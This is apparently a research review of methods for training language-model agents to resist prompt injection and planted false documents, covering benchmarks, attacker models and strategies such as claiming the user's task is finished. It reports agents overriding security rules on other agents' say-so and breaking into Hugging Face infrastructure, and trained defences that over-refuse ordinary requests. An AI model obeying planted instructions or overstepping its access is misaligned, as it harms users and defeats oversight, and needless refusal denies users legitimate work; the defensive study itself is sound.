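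Robustness rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal injection benchmark, whose attacks try to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. None of the published training examples put their attacks in tool results, so the model seems to have learned a general lesson about which instructions take priority and applied it there. However, the benchmark is private, and its attacks are static and resemble one that OpenAI had demonstrated on an older version of its Atlas browser. Because the score is perfect, the benchmark also can't reveal any remaining weaknesses.

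The gain was much smaller on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, where the score rose from 0.88 to 0.91. This benchmark mixes planted instructions with other conflicts between instructions of different ranks, so the effect on planted instructions alone is unclear. Neither benchmark tested whether the model would believe a false page or copy the tone of a hostile one.

Independent tests suggest that resisting users and resisting web pages are related but separate skills. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system's rules in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.83), but there were large exceptions, such as Grok 4.20, which scored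 92.7% on conflicts with users and 61.2% on those with tool results.

Resistance also varied with the type of planted instruction. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to extract information, 49.8% of attempts to change the format or language of the answer, and 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a tool had returned. Developers may have concentrated their training on leaks and unauthorised actions, which do more obvious damage, although the benchmark can't establish that. In a sample of 10,000 successful responses to tool conflicts, a judge model rated about 96% as fully or substantially completing the user's task, so the good scores did not come mainly from refusing.

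These scores can't directly confirm OpenAI's results, because GPT-5-Mini-R is an internal model that outsiders can't test. But OpenAI released the IH-Challenge tasks, so others can study them and use them to train different models.

### Follow-up training experiments

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA and Berkeley (2026) found that the tasks in IH-Challenge set rules against each other or against a request, but never make two complete tasks compete. For *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, they built 9,544 examples in which two complete tasks conflict. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's instruction in tags without obeying it.

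Users are unlikely to ask a chatbot to do the training task, but it gives the model practice at treating an instruction as material to work on, as it must when summarising a web page that contains planted instructions. The team measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance without one. After training, this figure rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it across four benchmarks that included injections in tool results, even though the training examples used only system and user messages. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command that it found in a software project's description. The trained model summarised the project and asked before running anything.

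Average performance on ordinary tasks changed little, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overdefensiveness. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, so their results support the idea that lessons about rank carry over but don't show that reinforcement learning is needed. They tested no adaptive attacks.

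Their motivating example came from OpenAI. During an evaluation, some of its agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules, and agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Messages between agents don't fit neatly into a ranking of system, developer, user and tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing methods depend on a set of roles fixed during training. A chatbot may use one tool from its own developer and another from a stranger, and a single rank for all tools can't distinguish them.

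The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning and retrieved content comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the team that later wrote *PIPETTE*. The team trained two small open models with a method called RETA. Before each action, each model reasons about whether that action follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't change however often they reword a planted instruction. The model earns rewards for this reasoning, for completing the request and for rejecting the task the attacker planted. Another model generates the training attacks and earns extra reward for finding new kinds.

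The team then tested the trained models against six adaptive methods, which revised their attacks in response to what the model did. None succeeded more than 10% of the time against either model, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%. The models kept most of their ability to complete ordinary tasks. Each method ran on 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the averages represent 7 and 9 successes in 240. Because the sample is small, one extra success changes a method's result by 2.5 percentage points.

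## Why training on more attacks can leave a model less protected

RETA's attack generator earns extra reward for new kinds of attack because its designers had seen that training without this reward can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by imitation on hand-written attacks and others from RL-Hammer, a program that learns to write injections by reinforcement. The average success rate across five families of held-out static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The same team studied the problem more closely in *PIPETTE*, which appeared in November 2026.

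### A stronger attacker and a weaker defence

Developers who train on attacks tend to assume that a stronger attacker provides better training material because it finds more weaknesses. He et al. tested this assumption with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two language models that other researchers had built to break existing defences. Each model is rewarded when text it plants, called an injection, makes the target carry out the attacker's task. The team ran each on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents handle shopping, software projects and daily errands, and saved every injection that worked.

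PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The two were closer against Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks and RL-Hammer broke 25.18%.

The team then trained copies of both models on each collection, using reinforcement learning for some and imitation for others. They tested the results on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attack methods that the training had not included. ChatInject is a static attack that copies the formatting of chat messages. TAP and Genetic adapt to the target over about 250 tries per task, and Genetic creates new attacks from the best earlier ones. The "worst case" below is the highest success rate among the three methods, with the number of tasks out of 40 in brackets. The last two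 columns give benign utility on 97 clean tasks.

| Model and training | Worst case, RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst case, PISmith's attacks | Benign utility, RL-Hammer's attacks | Benign utility, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 29.9% | 25.8% |
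| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 15.5% | 16.5% |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four settings. The exception was Qwen3-4B trained by imitation, where it did better by one task.

Only the gap for reinforcement on Qwen3-4B, 19 tasks against 11, is large, though. The other gaps between the two collections are one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be noise. Even the large gap isn't conclusive, because if the collections were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten, treating the two sets of results as independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the team chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

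The study is therefore stronger evidence that a bigger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm. That is still useful to know when a company advertises how many attacks it has tested. Zorz (2026), in the Help Net Security article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking how many of a vendor's thousands of successful attacks were really the same one.

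### One trick in many wordings

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to *mode collapse*, in which a model trained by reward settles on a narrow range of outputs that reliably earn it. An attacking program gets as much reward for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first. If it can derail the target by stating that the user's task is already finished, rewording that statement will keep earning reward across tasks, while trying something different will often earn nothing. The collection of attacks grows quickly, but a model trained on it gets most of its practice against one trick.

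Both attackers have features meant to prevent this. PISmith earns a bonus for less predictable word choice, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer can earn a reward for texts that differ in their wording or in their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers representing what a text is about. Its developers reported that it satisfied these checks by changing capitalization or putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. Names, addresses and account numbers also vary from task to task, so two injections that share a strategy can still score as very different.

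He and colleagues looked for collapse directly. They had one language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, and used these descriptions to build a list of recurring strategies for each attacker. Another model scored how well the list explained ChatInject's attacks, from 0 to 1. An attacker that kept finding useful new strategies should have scored higher as its list grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first 50 training steps.

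The drop in the score is odd, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. The team suggests that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones when the software compiled its list. If so, the score depends partly on how the list is made. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement. The team also does not claim that narrow coverage explains the whole gap.

To test the cause, the RETA project ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies, divided each run into five phases, and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these models rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. These trends fit the theory, but with the reward, the success rate started much higher and ended only 5 points lower than without it.

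### Imitation against reinforcement

In every comparison in the *PIPETTE* study, reinforcement learning withstood attackers less well than imitation, contrary to what Branwen had expected. With the same attacks in the training data, the worst case was 12.5–20% after imitation and 25–47.5% after reinforcement.

Imitation also reduced performance on clean tasks more, as the last two columns of the table show. The loss was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which had completed 40% of these tasks before training.

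He and colleagues attribute the difference to recovery from mistakes, which a model can practise in reinforcement learning but not in imitation. If imitation starts to teach the model to stop whenever a page contains something that sounds like a command, nothing in the training corrects the habit. The habit may even be part of why imitation gives better security, since an agent that gives up halfway through a task is less likely to reach the attacker's part of it.

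Reinforcement training usually gives one score to a whole attempt. If the attempt contains dozens of good steps and one bad one, the score doesn't show which step to change.

### Shortcuts and their cost to ordinary users

Narrow training can also make a model react to features unrelated to who gave an instruction. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless inputs to look for three such shortcuts in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign. They suspected that the models had learned to treat text as untrustworthy if it comes late in a prompt, contains words common in attacks, or covers an unfamiliar subject.

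A test of position used prompts that each contained two unrelated exam questions, and counted a refusal whenever no answer to a question could be found in the response. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the StruQ version of Llama refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The SecAlign version of Mistral refused 1% of the first and 90% of the second.

Llama's result is less damning than it looks, because the second question was in the part of the input reserved for outside data, where StruQ trains a model not to follow instructions. The system message did ask for both answers, so a perfect model would have given them, but leaving the second question unanswered was close to what the training had taught. For Mistral, both questions were in the user's own message, and the trained versions still refused 62% and 90% of the second ones, so a user who asked for two things at once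 would often get only one. When Li and colleagues put five questions in a prompt, the untrained Mistral kept answering, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question.

The evidence about trigger words is weaker. The researchers took 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. The untrained Llama wrongly answered yes for 7% of them, and its trained versions did so for 12% and 16%. For Mistral, the figure rose from 3% to 15% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The increases of 40 to 50 points that Li and colleagues emphasise came from two separate filters that screen prompts before a model sees them. The test also asked models to identify injections, not to answer the prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how often they would refuse users.

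For unfamiliar subjects, they report that average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ, with smaller drops for the other trained models. They describe these tests as having one question per prompt, but for three of the four trained models, the averages equal those from the test with two questions per prompt. The drops may therefore reflect the position effect again.

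Li and colleagues suggest also training the model on harmless examples that resemble attacks, but they did not test this. OpenAI took a similar approach in IH-Challenge, which includes tasks to discourage over-refusal.

### How PIPETTE collects attacks and trains on them

PIPETTE changes both the attacker and the training. It starts by sorting attacks by strategy. Whenever an injection works, a language model writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, and a method called *dictionary learning* looks for a small set of strategies from which it can rebuild all the explanations. It minimises

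½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X represents one explanation, each column of D represents one strategy, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalises a poor fit. The second penalises using many strategies, so near-duplicate explanations end up sharing the same few. PIPETTE uses 32 strategies, including pretending that the current task is over and presenting the attacker's aim as an item on a to-do list.

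The attacking program then earns an extra reward for attacks that the list doesn't explain:

coverage reward = A × (1 − E)

As before, A is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if not. E is the grader's score for how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A successful attack that uses a familiar trick has an E near 1 and earns almost no extra reward, even if its wording is unusual. An original attack that fails earns no extra reward, which stops the program from producing strange but useless text. PIPETTE rebuilds the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies on it, so a new trick stops earning the extra reward once it joins the list, and the program can't earn it again by returning to an old trick.

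PIPETTE broke more training tasks than either rival, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, and its attacks were also the best training material. He and colleagues first used them with the ordinary training methods, and the worst case fell in all four settings. It was 20.0% after reinforcement and 2.5% after imitation on Qwen3-4B, and 10.0% and 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, so having more attacks does no harm in itself. But the cause is harder to isolate because the collections differed in size as well as variety.

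Plain reinforcement learning still compares poorly with imitation in these results. On Qwen3-4B, imitation was now far more secure and completed 57 clean tasks, one fewer than reinforcement.

PIPETTE's own training method is meant to combine the benefits of both. The model first learns to make two checks before it acts. It checks the latest retrieved text for attempts to redirect it and, as in RETA, asks whether each planned action serves the user's request. It may use information from a page to serve that request but may not adopt a new goal from the page. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for making the checks and for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

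To find out which steps deserve credit, PIPETTE scores each token that the model wrote after reading an injection:

token score = log p(token | told to ignore the injection) − log p(token | told to obey it)

The model computes both probabilities during training, when the developer knows where the injection is. For the agent that should answer meeting requests but has read an instruction to forward confidential messages, words in a reply to a colleague are more likely when the model has been told to ignore the instruction, so they get positive scores. The outside address is more likely when the model has been told to obey, so it gets a negative score. A token with a probability of 60% when the model is told to ignore the instruction and 15% when it is told to obey would score log 4, or about 1.4. PIPETTE centres and caps these scores, multiplies them by 0.1, and adds them to the score for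 the whole attempt, so they adjust that score without replacing it.

The idea of judging single tokens came from earlier work by Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026). In *SecOPD*, they used the original model as a teacher. The model in training answers an input that contains an injection, and the teacher scores each token of the answer after reading the same input without the injection. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B in three ways on the same data and then attacked them with PISmith. The attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign (a successor to SecAlign that learns from pairs of answers), 61.2% against reinforcement with one score per answer, and 9.0% against token-by-token scoring. The training attacks were simple, so protection depends on what the model learns from each attack as well as on how varied the attacks are.

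He and colleagues compared the full PIPETTE method with these defences on the same 40 AgentDojo tasks. The figures are the success rates of the two adaptive attacks.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
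| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Benign utility stayed within about a point of the original on these three models. On Qwen3-4B, it rose from 60 completed tasks to 63. By comparison, SecOPD lowered Qwen3.6-27B's benign utility from 93.8% to 84.5%. During attacks, though, PIPETTE lowered the share of user tasks Qwen3.6-27B completed from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and to 90.0% under Genetic.

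Most of the protection seems to come from the attack collection and the ordinary reward. On Qwen3-4B, those two alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks lowered it to 2.4%, and adding the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The token scores mattered more for usefulness, raising completed clean tasks from 59 to 63, although four tasks is a small difference.

A 4-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, wrote the adaptive attacks, and its instructions weren't tailored to PIPETTE. An attacker with a better model or more tries would probably succeed more often. PIPETTE also collects all its attacks from the untrained model, so it can't find weaknesses that the training creates.

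### Attackers that keep up with the model

Other methods keep attacking the model as it learns. In ARLAS, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, an attacker and an agent train together. This can lead to a cycle in which the agent learns to resist the attacker's latest trick but forgets how to resist an older one, and the attacker then goes back to the older one. To prevent this, ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker at every stage and trains the agent against copies picked at random. The attacker always faces the newest agent, so it can't succeed with tricks that work only on older versions. The agent earns +1 for completing the task and −1 for either leaking the user's information or failing, so giving up is penalized as much as leaking.

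On new tasks in the web browser simulation used for training, the ARLAS agent was the safest of those tested, whichever attacker it faced. The benefit mostly disappeared on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B, and both models completed slightly more tasks. When Gemma was trained without the older attackers, its rate was 6.6%, which suggests that they helped. But SPAG, a rival method that doesn't use them, also reached 5.4%. Wang and colleagues report that ARLAS's attacks became more diverse during training, but they measured diversity by the distance between embeddings, the kind of measure that RL-Hammer could satisfy with irrelevant text.

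Like PIPETTE, RETA keeps its target fixed, and it varies its attacks by rewarding new strategies. To see which parts of the method mattered, He and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen3-4B with Genetic. It succeeded 50.0% of the time after reinforcement learning on static attacks alone, 17.5% after training on RETA's generated attacks, and 7.5% with the complete method, including the reasoning about the user's task. Benign utility rose at each step, from 44.3% to 55.7% to 60.8%, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model. RETA's much larger gains aren't directly comparable with those of ARLAS, because ARLAS's models started with far lower attack success rates.

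The strongest case for training on more attacks comes from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by Sizhe Chen's group, which had earlier developed StruQ and SecAlign. *SecPO* searches for a strong attack on each training example separately. In each round, a language model proposes eight versions of the attack, the model in training responds to them, and a judge picks the version that came closest to working. After 30 rounds, or 240 tries, the model in training is trained on the winner. The search always targets the latest version of that model, so the attacks adapt as it changes. No single attacking program learns from rewards, which removes the pressure behind mode collapse, although separate searches may still arrive at similar tricks.

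Three adaptive attack methods that were absent from training succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B an average of 89.6% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 10.5% against SecPO, while average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The difference would not have shown up with static attacks, which succeeded 1.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 1.4% against SecPO. Training the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks also reduced the average attack success rate, from 92.6% to 9.2%.

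Part of the gain came from a change to the training objective. The method behind Meta-SecAlign keeps a model useful by holding it close to its original behaviour, even on inputs with injections, where the developer wants to eliminate that behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead hold the model close to how the original model would have responded without the injection, which cut attack success by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

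### Telling a rule from a set of examples

That objective also gives a precise meaning to learning the rule. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal model with two properties, where *y* is any possible answer:

p_ideal(*y* | page with injection) = p_ideal(*y* | clean page)

p_ideal(*y* | clean page) = p_original(*y* | clean page)

The first condition is that planted instructions make no difference to the answer. The second is that training has changed nothing else. A model that refuses everything meets only the first, and an untrained model meets only the second. A model that has only learned its training examples meets the first condition only for attacks like those. The definition is a little too strict, because a chatbot that ignored an injection but warned the user about it would fail, even though many users would want the warning.

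No one can test every possible injection, so the practical approach is to change one feature at a time. Changing the wording is the easiest test, but it proves the least. Mishra and colleagues tested with paraphrases that were absent from training, so the model could not rely on memorised sentences. But the test attacks came from the same families as the training attacks, and the researchers limit their claim to known attacks and close relatives. Moving the injection tests whether the model relies on its position. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) places it at the start, middle or end of the input. A harder test would leave entire attack strategies out of training, which a list like PIPETTE's makes possible.

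An injection can also be easy to spot because of its subject, as when an order to send money appears in a page of medical notes. Chen and colleagues therefore examined 481 cases in which the injection was close to the user's own task, such as an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user had asked for a diagnosis. These attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO. Meta-SecAlign's training barely helped here, although the model scored well on static attacks.

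Harmless text needs the same treatment. A model that has learned the rule should answer the second of two questions and summarise an article about prompt injection without mistaking its vocabulary for an attack. It should also follow an instruction when the user types it and ignore the same instruction on a web page.

A model's own explanation is poor evidence that it has learned the rule. He and colleagues examined RETA's remaining failures and found cases where the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. In other cases, the model decided that information it needed for the user's task was unsafe, and abandoned the task.

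## Training chatbots to withstand false documents

An ideal model would answer as if a planted instruction weren't on the page. That rule doesn't help against a planted falsehood, because a false page makes the same kind of statements as a true one and contains no instruction to ignore. *ATM* (2024), an early attempt to train models against fabricated documents, points out that models rely heavily on documents when a question is rare. A planted page therefore has the most influence on questions the model knows least about.

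### Rewarding the right answer

Researchers usually start with questions whose answers they know. They give the model a mix of sound and fabricated documents, and a program awards 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model is asked where a company has its head office, and the recorded answer is Leeds. The model gets the company's own contact page, which gives Leeds, a business directory that someone has tampered with to give York, and a blog post that copied York from the directory. A model that goes with the majority answers York and scores 0, while one that considers who published each page answers Leeds and scores 1. But a model that ignores all three documents and remembers Leeds from its original training also scores 1, and the reward strengthens that habit just as much. If the company later moves to York and all three pages report the move, the model that learned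 to distrust documents will still answer Leeds, whereas the one that learned to check sources will give the new address.

The reward from this shortcut depends on the training questions. If the model's memory is right for a fraction *m* of them and the documents are right for a fraction *d*, the average reward is *m* when the model ignores the documents and *d* when it follows them. When half the documents are false, a model that remembers 80% of the answers does better by ignoring them. Developers can counter this by adding questions that the model can answer only from the documents.

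### Memory against sources

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measured the trade-off between relying on memory and relying on documents. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of fetched documents. The paper's method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the model answer each question both from memory and with documents. If the answer from memory is right, training makes the model more likely to give it even when it also has the documents. If the answer from memory is wrong, the method reduces the penalty, sometimes to a hundredth of its usual size, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory altogether.

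The training used correct and false documents in equal proportion. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained this way with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, on one set of questions with several conflicting facts.

| Memory | Documents | Right answers, ordinary reinforcement | Right answers, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
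| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% |

The model gained 33 points where its memory was right and the documents were wrong, and lost only 3 where its memory was wrong and the documents were right, which seems a good tradeoff. However, the third row doesn't separate facts the model never learned from facts that have changed since it learned them, and stale answers come from the facts that have changed. The researchers knew of this danger, which they call overcorrection, and tried to limit it by adding a term to the score for answers based on documents.

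The training also works only if the model has the right answer in memory. Over all questions with false documents, including those the model couldn't answer from memory, accuracy rose from 8–13% before training to 29–44% after. On the simplest questions, the trained model got 29.4% right with false documents, while the untrained model got 32.3% right with no documents. Knowledgeable-R1 also did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement training on two datasets it hadn't trained on, but the misleading passages in those were irrelevant rather than fabricated.

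### Attackers that write false documents

A fixed stock of false documents has the same weakness as a fixed stock of injections, so some researchers generate new ones during training. *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to systems that search several times before answering. In these systems, an early falsehood can misdirect later searches. A reward model rates the accuracy of the answers, and the attacker rewrites documents to lower that rating, using written suggestions for changes, called "text gradients". The defending model then learns from the rewritten documents by reinforcement. Training alternates between these two steps and moves from easy examples to hard ones. Ren and colleagues report that their method outperformed others on multi-step benchmarks under several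 kinds of noise.

In a similar loop, *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) measures damage by *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a correct answer of *n* tokens,

perplexity = p(correct answer | question, documents)^(−1/n)

The attacker learns to prefer fabricated documents that most raise the chatbot's perplexity on the correct answer. If a document lowers the typical probability of each token in that answer from 0.5 to 0.1, perplexity rises from 2 to 10. Computing this perplexity requires the correct answer, so the attacker can train only on questions whose answers are already known. The defender's training includes a term that keeps its answer probabilities similar with and without the attack.

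Such an attacker may keep producing similar documents, so showing that the protection extends further requires test documents from another source.

### Many copies of one claim

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran such a test in *EchoSpec*, studying a common situation on the web in which many pages repeat a claim but only one original source settles it. Their models searched 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times per question and saw the top three results each time. One question was when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. According to Wikipedia, Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887. The researchers added eight short pages giving the year as 1890. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, read three of them and answered 1890 after a single search.

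Across a dozen models and agents, eight such copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been right without them, even though the original article was still available. Three agents that the team examined closely switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time when they had found the original, and 70–85% of the time when they hadn't. They usually didn't find it, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped searching.

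This helps reconcile two other findings. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one plausible false article at the top of the results made the accuracy of six frontier models collapse, although true pages were available and the models could have kept searching. But on health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models could withstand harmful documents if helpful ones were retrieved alongside them. A true page does little good until the model fetches it, and even then it isn't always enough. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the original twice as often but still gave the false answer in 55.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. Some of its extra searches were for the false answer.

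Ordinary reinforcement learning made matters worse. It gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for abstaining, so a guess can never hurt. Within 100 training steps, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-7B abstained after the researchers had removed the evidence fell from 47% to 3–14%. Yang and colleagues used a different set of rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after finding the original source | 1 |
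| Abstains when the source is gone | 1 |
| Answers correctly without finding the source | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the source is available | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | −λ |

Once a model has found the source and has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)λ. That beats abstaining when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The team set λ at 0.1, which makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 9%. For medical questions a developer might prefer a λ of 9, which raises the threshold to 90%.

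The usual formula for advantages divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of λ when every attempt in a group is either an abstention or a wrong answer. Models trained this way learned to abstain on 61–79% of questions they could have answered. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

Even then, reinforcement alone did not help against the copies, because the models so rarely searched past them that there was little success to reward. The team first had a larger model search successfully with hints, then trained the smaller model to imitate those searches without the hints. Eight copies misled the model 69% of the time after reinforcement alone, 47% after imitation alone and 29% after both.

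The model Qwen3-32B wrote all the false claims used in training. Another model, Phi-4, wrote those for half of the test. The figures show how often Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to the false one when it was given eight copies of the false claim.

| | Same writer as in training | New writer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| After training | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| After training, original source found | 5.6% | 13.0% |
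| After training, original source not found | 31.9% | 57.0% |

Training cut failures by 38 points on false documents by the familiar writer and by 22 points on those by the new one. The search habit carried over well, since the model found the original source about as often in both cases (28% and 24%). But when it missed the source, it abstained 31% of the time with the familiar writer and 15% with the new one, so it had partly learned to be wary of a particular style. The new writer differed only in style, and both produced bare claims with one answer swapped for another, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle a forged news report or a fake scientific paper.

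The models were also small, and the questions were hard. The trained model answered 17% of all questions correctly with eight false copies present and 27% with none. The untrained model answered about 6% correctly with the false copies and about 18% without them.

### Planted pages in deployed chatbots

Fake papers have already led commercial chatbots to describe an invented disease as real. Researchers at Gothenburg University made up an eye disease, bixonimania, and put papers about it online. According to Futurism, the papers' references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* should have exposed the hoax. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match.

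Two years later, ChatGPT told the journal Nature that bixonimania was probably made up, then called the disease real a few days after that. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that the technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. It may have improved, but ChatGPT's reversal within days is poor evidence of a lasting repair.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) attributes the answers to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, so live search may not have been the cause. If the fake papers got into the training data, teaching a model to favor what it learned in training over retrieved sources would make it keep presenting the invented disease as real, even when those sources contradicted it.

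Recent tests suggest that planted claims succeed mainly where nothing contradicts them. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, probably because it had no competing pages. Posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Propaganda on well-covered subjects is also less successful. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

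A published correction doesn't always help, though. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it wrote about those claims.

Chatbots seldom warn shoppers about risky sites. A company called Podqi asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini about 151 brands, including where to buy their products. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Most of these sites probably exist to fool shoppers directly, rather than through chatbots.

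Google's spam policies for websites now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, although Google calls this a clarification of what it already enforced. Removing planted pages from search results could stop them from crowding out better ones without requiring the model to tell them apart.

### When the documents can't settle the question

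Sometimes nothing in the retrieved text shows whether it is true. Suppose only one web page mentions a contest and names its winner, as with Germain's ranking of hot-dog eaters. The page could read the same whether or not the contest took place. A model that receives the same text in both cases will give the same answers, so no amount of training can make it reliably right in both.

Training can still teach a model useful habits for such cases, such as searching again, looking for whoever first made the claim, telling the user that it comes from a single website, or declining to answer. It is hard to teach a model to use these habits only when the evidence calls for them. After EchoSpec's training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 38% of questions whose source the researchers had removed, but also 28% of those whose source was available.

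The reward also requires a source to treat as true. Yang and colleagues used the original Wikipedia article. In some training examples, they edited that article to state a different answer and rewarded the model for giving the new one, because a model should notice when a source has been updated. This training would also lead the model to repeat a false answer if an attacker had edited the article.

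## Tests in which attackers adapt to a known defence

RETA, PIPETTE and SecPO were tested by their own developers, who aren't always the best people to break what they built. From 2025 on, other researchers studied how published defences worked and then attacked them. Most of these defences failed, although most had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero.

### The defender moves first

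Once a developer releases a model, it stays the same until the next update, while an attacker can try something, see how it fails and try again. The attacker needs to find only one attack that the developer didn't foresee. In a static test, by contrast, the attacks existed before the defence, so the developer has had a chance to study them and may even have trained on them.

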